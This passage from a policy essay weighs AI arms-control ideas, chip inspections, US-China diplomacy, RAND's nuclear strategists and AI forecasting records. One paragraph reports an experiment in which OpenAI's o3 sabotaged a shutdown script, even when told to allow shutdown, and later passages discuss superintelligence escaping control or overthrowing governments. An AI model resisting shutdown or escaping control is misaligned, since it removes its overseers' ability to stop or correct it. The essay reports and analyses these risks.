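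Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), described how a treaty could use such accounts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The chips' owners would keep records showing how the model had reached that state, and inspectors would compare the two for a sample of chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

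Sampling would keep inspections manageable. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

But this would not catch anyone whose chips aren't on the register. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could exceed MIRI's ceiling a hundredfold in less than ten months, and DeepSeek reportedly had five times as many chips in early 2025. A treaty would therefore depend on how well its members could account for chips sold before it took effect, and smuggling makes this harder. Dodge and Hochberg mention three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

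Dodge and Hochberg conclude that computing power isn't suited to inspections or ceilings. This is hard to reconcile with their strategy, which requires the United States to keep China from buying chips, renting them through cloud services or using those already in circulation. If governments can trace chips well enough to do that, they can probably count many of them for a treaty. A treaty would still be harder in one way, because the United States can monitor its exports on its own, while inspectors would need China's permission to enter Chinese data centres.

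Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until people can build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, so counting chips probably couldn't support a permanent ban. It could support a treaty for some years, which might be long enough to make progress on safety.

China may also suspect that counting chips is a way to contain it. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea of using computing power as a chokepoint first became popular among AI alignment researchers, and American policy gradually made China the main target. Beijing might see an international chip register as a better-organised embargo. MIRI's draft agreement could address this concern, because members would refuse to sell advanced chips only to countries outside it. That would give China a reason to join, but Dodge and Hochberg want to prevent China from being supplied with chips.

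### When both sides fear the same disaster

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, because either could lose the race, stumble into a war or lose control of AI. Like the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, this argument is based only on each state's own interests, so a realist can accept it.

Grieco's formula shows how such a fear could change a government's choice. Earlier, the United States refused the treaty if *k* was above 1.7, because refusing left it no worse off. If there is instead a 50% chance of a disaster worth −10 to both countries without a treaty, refusing is worth −5 on average, and the United States should sign unless *k* is above about 3.3. It still dislikes China's larger gain, but it now has more to lose by refusing. So realism can predict restraint, as long as both governments believe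 the danger is real.

Dodge and Hochberg's own paper offers some evidence of that danger. It describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still bypassed the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg call it incredibly important to control the spread of such technology, but they don't consider that China might have the same worry. They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the paper, which may be why it fits awkwardly with the rest.

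Some forms of cooperation need little trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Such sharing doesn't slow AI development, but it requires no inspectors, and no state can gain by cheating on it.

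The Cold War also produced treaties that imposed real limits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. The response was slow, but the violation gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage in the meantime.

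Dodge and Hochberg follow the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. The 1987 treaty is hard to reconcile with his claim, although Gray's defenders can reply that Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to end the rivalry. Missiles are also much easier to count than uses of AI. The Cold War therefore shows that rivals can accept limits and inspections, but not that they could do so for a technology in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

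Political relations can change too. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, finds it remarkable that people who predict breathtaking technological change often assume hostility between the United States and China will stay the same. A serious AI accident might change that relationship, as the Cuban missile crisis changed relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

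### How Beijing and the strategists answered the slowdown calls

In September 2026, Amodei's call to slow AI development tested some of these arguments. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering".

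Two months earlier, Dodge and Hochberg had written that China strongly favoured AI arms control because it was behind. On that theory, Beijing should have welcomed an American slowdown. But Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that treated both countries alike.

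Reactions to the US debate over an AI moratorium fit the realist view that rivals look for a hidden advantage in each other's proposals. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. It also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. People in each country warned that slowing down would help the other.

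Most of the strategists who responded were more interested in making a slowdown work than in refuting it. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Treasury official, thought an indefinite pause impractical if people are bound to invent the technology sooner or later. He saw more hope in slowing progress just enough to get safeguards in place. But "sooner or later" could be a long time, and MIRI would count a 20-year delay as a great success. Martin also noted that investors would punish companies for slowing down.

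Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said companies would need to agree on whether to limit models' abilities, computing power or the resources used for new models. They would also need a way to check compliance, and government support to stop anyone from defecting. Singer called the science of verification "nascent", and thought China's position might change if its companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is more optimistic than the realist view because it treats China's position as a judgment about danger that could change with new evidence.

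The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published several responses within about a day. Its experts assessed the company leaders' commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) urged the two presidents to put the threat from advanced AI at the top of their agenda. The full title of *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises readers not to count them out.

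### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks later. The White House said they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to use the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing didn't immediately comment on the White House statements (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

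They met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should remain "always under human control".

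| Subject | Who announced it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | The White House | Official American statement |
| A dialogue on AI (September) | The White House | Official American statement |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | China | General principle in the Chinese account |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump | Spoken, without details |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI (November) | Bessent | Spoken |
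| Limits on training runs or chips | Nobody | None |

Nothing on this list would require either country to train a smaller model or admit an inspector. Even the promise about military decisions would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it. Realists would expect rivals to make promises like these, since they give up almost nothing by doing so.

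Neither government publicly showed the fear of AI that might make a realist choose restraint. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, but his foreign ministry had just called similar concerns fearmongering. Either leader may be more worried in private.

Still, the channel for reporting incidents could be valuable. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a powerful model, a warning might help the other country protect its networks and avoid mistaking the model's actions for an attack. Each government has a selfish reason to want such warnings, though it might be reluctant to send an embarrassing one.

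Cold War arms control began in a similar way. The superpowers set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. Amodei, by contrast, was worried about what AI might do within six to twelve months when he called for a slowdown.

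## The civilians who founded nuclear strategy at RAND

Few of the people who proposed racing, sabotage or a treaty had trained as strategists, and neither had most of the civilians who worked out American nuclear strategy in the 1950s. Some writers on AI look to that period for a model. Hendrycks and colleagues liken their strategy for superintelligence to Herman Kahn's analysis of nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wants someone to do for AI what Henry Kissinger, then a young academic, did for nuclear weapons in a 1957 book.

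Kissinger made his name at Harvard, but Kahn and several others made theirs at RAND. They had at least one clear success and one damaging mistake.

### Who they were

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1945 to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war. RAND became a separate non-profit organisation in 1948, but Johnson points out in *A Litany of Horrors* that most of its money still came from the Air Force. In a collection of essays RAND published in 1996 for the project's fiftieth anniversary, James Digby, who worked there for 40 years, recalls that most of the early staff knew little about air strategy. Several had served in the war, but in junior or technical jobs. One colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and another organised games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces.

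Four of the civilians became especially well known:

- **Bernard Brodie** studied international relations at the University of Chicago and wrote about naval strategy before the United States entered the Second World War. In 1946 he argued that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars and must now exist mainly to avert them.
- **Albert Wohlstetter** studied mathematical logic, managed quality control at a wartime factory and then worked for a company that made prefabricated houses. The company was folding when he joined RAND as a part-time consultant in 1951. His wife Roberta, who already worked there, had arranged the meeting that got him the job.
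- **Herman Kahn** studied physics and did calculations for hydrogen bombs before he turned to civil defence and nuclear war.
- **Thomas Schelling** was an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. He studied bargaining and used game theory to explain how threats work.

Brodie is a poor example of the brilliant outsider. He had no military career, but he had studied war for years before Hiroshima, and a university today would call him a security scholar. Zellen, who wrote a thesis on him, credits him with helping to bridge the gap between civilian theorists and the armed forces. Wohlstetter is a better test of whether someone from an unrelated field can learn strategy on the job.

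### Where to put the bombers

In May 1951 the head of RAND's economics division passed Wohlstetter a question from the Air Force about how to base its bombers overseas. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of the Wohlstetters' writings, reports that he first took it for a routine logistics problem. After thinking about it for a weekend, he decided it was more interesting.

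The Air Force planned to keep about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers at 30 bases in the United States and move nearly all the combat-ready ones overseas when war began. It would use about 70 overseas bases, half of them for launching attacks and half for stopovers. The bombers needed these bases because they could fly only 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, and targets in the Soviet industrial heartland were at least 3,300 miles from the bases in the United States.

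*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing American bombers by the distance from each base to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields the Soviet Union could use to attack it. The last distance changed the problem because bases close enough to make bombing the Soviet Union easy were also within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

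They then calculated the cost of each arrangement. Bombers could fly from the United States and refuel in the air, but the tankers were expensive. Extending a B-47's radius to 3,600 miles this way tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied it by ten. To destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets, a force that refuelled in the air would cost 3.2 times as much as one that landed to refuel at overseas bases.

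Their most important finding was how few American bombers might survive a Soviet attack. If the medium bombers had too little warning, 120 atomic bombs dropped on their American bases could destroy 75–85% of them, leaving 240–400 out of 1,600. With enough warning, less than 20% would be lost, leaving at least 1,280. Bombers overseas were in even more danger. Five-sixths of the planned bases there were within 100 miles of the sea, so crews would usually have too little time to escape. A few bombs could destroy most of the force that had survived at home once it moved overseas.

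The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refuelling, so that each aircraft would be exposed for a small fraction of the time. They also wanted better radar and a rule that the bombers would take off automatically if enough unidentified aircraft appeared.

When Wohlstetter didn't know a number, he chose a value that favoured the plan he doubted. If the plan still did much worse than the alternatives, its supporters couldn't defend it by disputing his guesses. RAND used the same method in a follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), which generally assumed that Soviet forces were weaker than American intelligence believed. Even under those assumptions, a well-planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from retaliating on any large scale.

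It's less clear how much this work changed the Air Force. Henry Rowen, one of the team, writes in the collection by Zarate and Sokolski that the Air Force soon acted to protect its nuclear forces better. Digby remembers that it resisted the advice at first and followed it only around 1960, when Rowen persuaded it to put Atlas missiles in underground silos. According to the 1954 study, Air Force plans were already moving towards the team's preferred system. By the 1960s the main American bomber, the B-52, flew from bases at home but refuelled in the air, which the team had considered the expensive option.

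The Air Force seems to have accepted the warning about vulnerability more fully than the remedy. Some of its own analysts had reached the same conclusion independently. RAND lists several military studies from 1953 and 1954 that found the bombers vulnerable to surprise attack. Wohlstetter's team probably sped up a change that would have come anyway, though having it a few years earlier could have mattered a great deal.

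### The missile gap

Wohlstetter's team could look up most of what they needed because bombers and their bases already existed. Predictions about long-range missiles, which did not yet exist, went badly wrong.

In February 1954, more than three years before the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the planned defences would be useless against missiles that arrived with almost no warning. RAND later recommended shelters for aircraft and crews, because early missiles would be too inaccurate to hit a shelter directly.

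But the urgency of the problem depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. After Sputnik, the first satellite, reached orbit in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted a rapid build-up.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by the middle of 1961 |
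| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later evidence | 4 operational missiles in 1961 |

The 1958 forecast was therefore more than a hundred times too high for 1961. It was an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave missiles priority, which Moscow didn't do. American satellites revealed the mistake. Other researchers at RAND had promoted satellite photography since the 1940s, so the organisation also deserves some credit for the correction.

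The civilians helped to spread alarm about a missile gap, though they didn't invent the forecast. Several of them contributed to the Gaither committee, whose secret report to President Eisenhower in November 1957 warned that Soviet missiles might leave American bombers almost defenceless by 1959. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that the shock of Sputnik had nearly worn off without changing much. The essay reached a wide audience when *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

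Rowen defends Wohlstetter by saying he never argued from a gap in numbers, which is largely right. In its 1956 study, RAND called matching the Soviet Union plane for plane "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence", because a country with more bombers could still lose them all on the ground. But an attacker does need enough missiles to hit every base at about the same moment. The plan that Wohlstetter's team studied used 30 American bases, so four missiles would have been far too few. The Soviet Union would have needed at least 30, and in practice many more, because early missiles often failed.

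In 1956, RAND's analysts justified expecting the worst by noting that American intelligence had underestimated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons before. They also cited Pearl Harbor as evidence that Moscow might not be too cautious to attack. In November 1941, American officers had judged that Japan was unlikely to risk a war, while Japanese planners were debating whether an attack on Pearl Harbor had a 60% or a 40% chance of success. Japan attacked even though most of the planners thought the lower figure more likely.

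This is a fair reason to protect the bombers even if an attack is unlikely, but it is no basis for estimating how many missiles a particular government will build. Wohlstetter's method of favouring the other side's case would have helped here too, if someone had used it to ask whether the expensive new programmes still made sense if the Soviet Union had only ten missiles.

### What the critics said

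P. M. S. Blackett was well placed to judge the civilians' methods. He had won the Nobel Prize in physics and directed research on naval operations for the British Admiralty during the war. His group had found from records of sinkings that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones, and the navy could test this by sailing larger convoys. In the early 1960s he objected that the new strategists were doing similar calculations about a kind of war that had never happened. He also thought the nuclear balance was much less delicate than Wohlstetter did. After the missile gap disappeared, he argued that the Soviet force was so small that it looked meant for retaliation, since a state planning a first strike would have built a far larger one.

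Wohlstetter replied that distinguished scientists such as Blackett were relying on their prestige and hadn't done the detailed work on bases, costs and weapons. He had a point about some of them. But Blackett was right about the Soviet missile force, and detailed work on American bases could not have shown what Soviet leaders intended.

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory himself, attacked the use of probabilities in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year. Nobody has a comparable record of nuclear wars, so a strategist who puts the risk at 5% is expressing a belief, however precise the number looks. Rapoport also worried that people who got used to such calculations would stop asking whether it was right to threaten millions of civilians.

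In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that deterrence theorists passed off political opinions as science. For example, a theorist might build a model on the assumption that Soviet leaders would attack whenever the odds favoured them. This is a claim about Soviet politics, though it looks technical, and a logician or physicist has no special knowledge of Soviet politics.

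The war in Vietnam made such criticism more common. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote in April 1967 that the strategists didn't know much more about war than the generals did, and that many of their institutes could not survive for long without government contracts. Schelling had described how a state could force an enemy to change course by gradually increasing the harm it inflicted. The American bombing of North Vietnam followed a similar logic, and it wasn't working. The reviewer conceded that blaming a general theory for one war was perhaps unfair, but thought it reasonable to ask where the theory did apply.

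Later historians disagreed about how much the civilians had mattered. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan took their influence seriously but concluded that they had failed to make nuclear war controllable. Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that politicians mostly used such experts to justify what they already wanted to do. Lawrence Freedman found in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981) that strategists kept returning to the same few ideas and never worked out a convincing way to use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed.

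Kuklick's view fits the basing study fairly well, since the Air Force was already heading in the direction the team recommended, but it fits the 1960s less well. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, read a RAND book on the economics of defence shortly before taking office. He hired Charles Hitch, who had co-written it, along with Rowen and other RAND analysts. They had a lasting influence on how the Pentagon compared weapons and budgets, though it came more from their knowledge of economics than from any theory of nuclear war.

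### How AI-risk strategists compare

RAND's researchers visited bomber bases, and the Air Force gave them wide access to its plans, intelligence and technical data, including military secrets. AI-risk strategists often know more about AI than the government does. Amodei, for example, can examine models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. But few of these strategists can find out how well China hides its submarines or what American hackers could do to a Chinese data centre, and their strategies depend on those facts too. Eric Schmidt, who has advised the Pentagon, is a partial exception.

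Wohlstetter also had a client that could test parts of his advice. The Air Staff appointed a committee to examine his team's first report in 1953, and a commander could time how long crews took to get their bombers airborne. Nobody could test the theory as a whole. In a 2015 dissertation, Szalai calls claims about the laws of a "non-event like nuclear war" highly problematic.

No government commissioned MAIM or MIRI's treaty, but officials could still test parts of them. For example, one country could hide a training run in one of its own data centres and see whether an ally's inspectors found it. A president would learn more from the result than from another essay on whether inspections can work.

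Air Force money gave RAND a reason to please the Air Force, although Wohlstetter's team still told officers things that many of them didn't want to hear. Donors and AI companies likewise pay for much of the work on AI risk. Amodei is in an odder position than anyone at RAND was, because he proposes rules for an industry in which his own company competes.

The difference in experience is large in some cases. Wohlstetter worked on bombers and missiles for more than seven years before his essay made him famous. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* less than two months after leaving OpenAI. Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of AI for over two decades, but for most of that time he wrote about how AI might behave rather than how states behave.

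Long preparation isn't essential, though. Brodie published his most famous idea within a year of Hiroshima, and it has held up better than much of what came later. But Rowen quotes Schelling's view that the United States took at least two decades after 1945 to learn how to think about nuclear weapons policy. If Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's timelines are right, there will be less time than that to learn how to think about superintelligence.

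The RAND strategists and the AI-risk community have both had expert critics, but at different stages. In their 1959 memo *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen thank more than 30 RAND colleagues, including Brodie and Schelling, for criticism and advice. A general publicly attacked Wohlstetter's views on overseas bases, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* carries Wohlstetter's reply from May 1960. Critics at RAND responded to MAIM within days, but after it had appeared in TIME.

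Publishing early has an advantage too. The first report on bomber bases was top secret, so people like Blackett had to dispute its conclusions without seeing the evidence. Anyone can read the case for MAIM, and Abecassis, Arnold and Mazarr found different weaknesses in it within six months. An open debate among strangers may be a decent substitute for a tough internal review, if the proposal's proponents revise it in response. Hendrycks and Khoja clarified MAIM but gave up very little of it.

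The most important difference is that the atomic bomb already existed. By 1951 engineers had measured its blast, and Wohlstetter could look up a bomber's range and the price of a tanker. There are no such data on what a superintelligence could do. Proposals about existing AI, such as securing model weights or counting chips, are closer to the basing study. Claims about who would win a war with superintelligence are more like the missile forecasts of 1958, although those forecasters were dealing with a known kind of weapon.

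Wohlstetter and Hoffman's early paper shows that people can sometimes reason well about a weapon before it exists. The two men knew enough physics to see that a missile would arrive too quickly for the bombers to escape, whatever its exact design. Similarly, one can be fairly sure that a state will worry about a rival's superintelligence without knowing how the superintelligence will work. It is much harder to predict when the resulting advantage will come or how large it will be, as it was for Soviet missiles.

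The RAND civilians show that outsiders can found a field. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician who had worked in prefabricated housing, noticed that Air Force plans had neglected the danger of a first strike, and his ideas about surviving one are still in use. So it would be a mistake to dismiss Hendrycks or Yudkowsky just because they never studied war.

But the famous strategists are a selected group. RAND admits in its anniversary essays that some of its bold ideas were wrong about the future, and most people who had such ideas are now obscure. Even the famous ones were unreliable. Brodie wrote in 1946 that armed forces must exist mainly to avert wars, but by 1966 he was suggesting that "imaginative use" of special nuclear weapons might have gone far towards defeating the Viet Cong.

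## Who is qualified to judge which part of a strategy?

Brodie was right about deterrence in 1946 and badly wrong about Vietnam twenty years later, so readers can't trust even the most impressive strategist on everything. They could instead split each strategy into parts, relying on AI forecasters for what AI will be able to do and when, and on strategists for how states would respond. For example, the case for racing requires that superintelligence arrive soon and that it let its owner dominate a nuclear-armed rival. A machine-learning researcher is better placed to judge the first claim, and a deterrence scholar the second.

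### Strategists who leave the forecasting to others

Some strategists already limit themselves to the questions their own field can answer. Weisiger writes as a scholar of international security who is "not equipped to speak with confidence" about whether AGI is imminent, and asks only what AGI would mean for war.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon discusses five security problems listed by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND. He thinks sudden wonder weapons and a shift in the global balance of power are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He thinks governments should worry more about AI helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and to some extent about instability between states. He says he has no considered views on the fifth problem, AI that acts on its own and threatens everyone.

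AI forecasters seem less inclined to keep to their own subject. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project posted in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts of when AI systems will automate AI research. They also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and predicted that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system. They may be right, but the last two are judgments about governments and spies.

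### What the division does to the numbers

Suppose a forecaster and a strategist each estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives soon and the chance that, if it does, it would let one state dominate the others. The numbers are invented.

| | Superintelligence soon | Dominance, if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The strategist | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
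| Each on their own subject | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The forecaster's estimate is 30% and the strategist's is 0.5%, a 60-fold difference. They differ by a factor of six on arrival and a factor of ten on dominance. If we rely on each only for the question they know best, using the forecaster's estimate for arrival and the strategist's for dominance, the combined estimate is 3%.

The division is useful because it separates two beliefs that people tend to hold together. Someone can expect superintelligence within a few years and still doubt that the winner could disarm China. In this example, the chance of dominance would rise only to 5% even if superintelligence were certain.

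But the moderate result doesn't show that the right expert answered each question, because any mixture of a high estimate and a low one will fall in the middle. If the strategist judged when superintelligence would arrive and the forecaster judged whether it would bring dominance, the answer would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

### Where the parts don't come apart

The two experts may also be thinking of different systems. Suppose the forecaster's 0.6 consists of a 0.4 chance of a system that works like a superb military staff and a 0.2 chance of one that does a century of weapons research in a decade. Suppose also that the strategist gave 0.05 with only the first kind in mind, and would say 0.3 for the second. The chance of dominance is then 0.4 × 0.05 plus 0.2 × 0.3, or 8%, nearly three times the earlier answer, although neither expert has changed their mind.

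The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues didn't ask contributors to use a particular definition of AGI, and Fearon's definition is deliberately very broad. Participants in a January 2026 workshop summarised by FAS (2026) thought that definitions based on test scores were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred criteria that are more useful to a strategist: whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

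Forecasts about AI also depend on what states do. Lifland and colleagues give their dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development much. If the forecaster's 0.6 rests on the same assumption, only a strategist can correct it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a treaty, sabotage or a war over Taiwan lowers the probability of superintelligence soon from 0.6 to 0.2. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.48.

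It is even harder to say who should judge what leaders will believe. Weisiger expects military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders accept claims that overstate its immediate impact. Forecasters can change those beliefs by publishing. On 19 November 2026 Defense One, a news site read by American officials and officers, ran Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), which reported experts saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. If readers in the Pentagon respond by preparing for a race, and Beijing notices, the forecast will have helped to cause the behaviour that strategists are trying to predict.

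Oscar Delaney's estimate for MAIM has the same difficulty. The first step in his IAPS review, that China would fear an American superintelligence, depends on how fast AI improves, what Chinese spies can see, and whether officials draw the right conclusions. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Judging how long that scepticism will last requires a knowledge of Chinese politics that few AI forecasters or deterrence theorists have. The later steps also affect the earlier ones, because China is less likely to attempt sabotage if it expects the United States to escalate. Three experts would therefore have to talk to one another before each could give an estimate.

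Neither discipline fully covers an AI that acts for itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano knows far more than most people about how AI systems go wrong, but whether a government falls also depends on its armed forces, its communications and how quickly officials realise what is happening.

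Strategists know more about those things, but they have studied opponents with territory, populations and leaders to threaten. Rendall and colleagues argue that an escaped superintelligence might take charge of an international order that has never had a ruler, and they call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". Fearon's disclaimer is honest, but a government that relied on his chapter would still need someone else's advice on the subject. Other strategists do discuss it. CNAS (2025), the security think tank behind *Superpowers and AGI*, warned policymakers that a technology smarter than humans might escape human control systems.

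### How the forecasters have done

In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It's too early to check that forecast, but researchers' forecasts on narrower questions have already proved far too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared many forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months.

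| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on an expert panel | By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
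| Superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to expect whatever these company heads predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have discounted their forecasts much more, since they also had products to sell and money to raise.

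Forecasters made fewer mistakes about the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by late 2026, and so far it has had none.

On some measures, AI has progressed more slowly than the more aggressive scenarios predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they revised that figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, seems to have been more accurate. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

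Aschenbrenner's record supports the division of labour, because he has been more accurate about AI, the subject he worked in, than about how governments and competitors would behave. By mid-2026, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), three of his eight major predictions were on track, one was wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade. The three on track concerned what models can do, how fast effective computing power grows and how much companies invest. He was wrong that freely available models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead. Dubach's separate check found that Aschenbrenner's political predictions had mostly failed so far. The scorecard, written with substantial help from Claude, cautions that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so scorecards like this tend to leave out the strategic claims that may matter most.

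Good forecasters have also changed their dates a lot. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), three of the people behind *AI 2027* moved towards later dates during 2025, and two of them "snapped back" early in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

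Lifland and colleagues then worked out from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. After the METR report, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

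Others published their views over the next two weeks. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, described moving over three months from expecting superintelligence to take at least most of a decade to expecting it by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the shift toward earlier dates but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

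Several forecasters made similar revisions partly because of the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind that report. If METR's estimate is too high, these forecasters are probably all wrong in the same direction. Forecasters who had seen the report still disagreed widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

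A strategist who relies on someone else's AI forecast has to choose one, and it may be out of date within months. The best evidence shows that people who study AI have usually predicted its progress more accurately than people who don't, and that most people in both groups underestimated how fast it would be, but it doesn't support a forecast of any particular year.

### How the strategists have done

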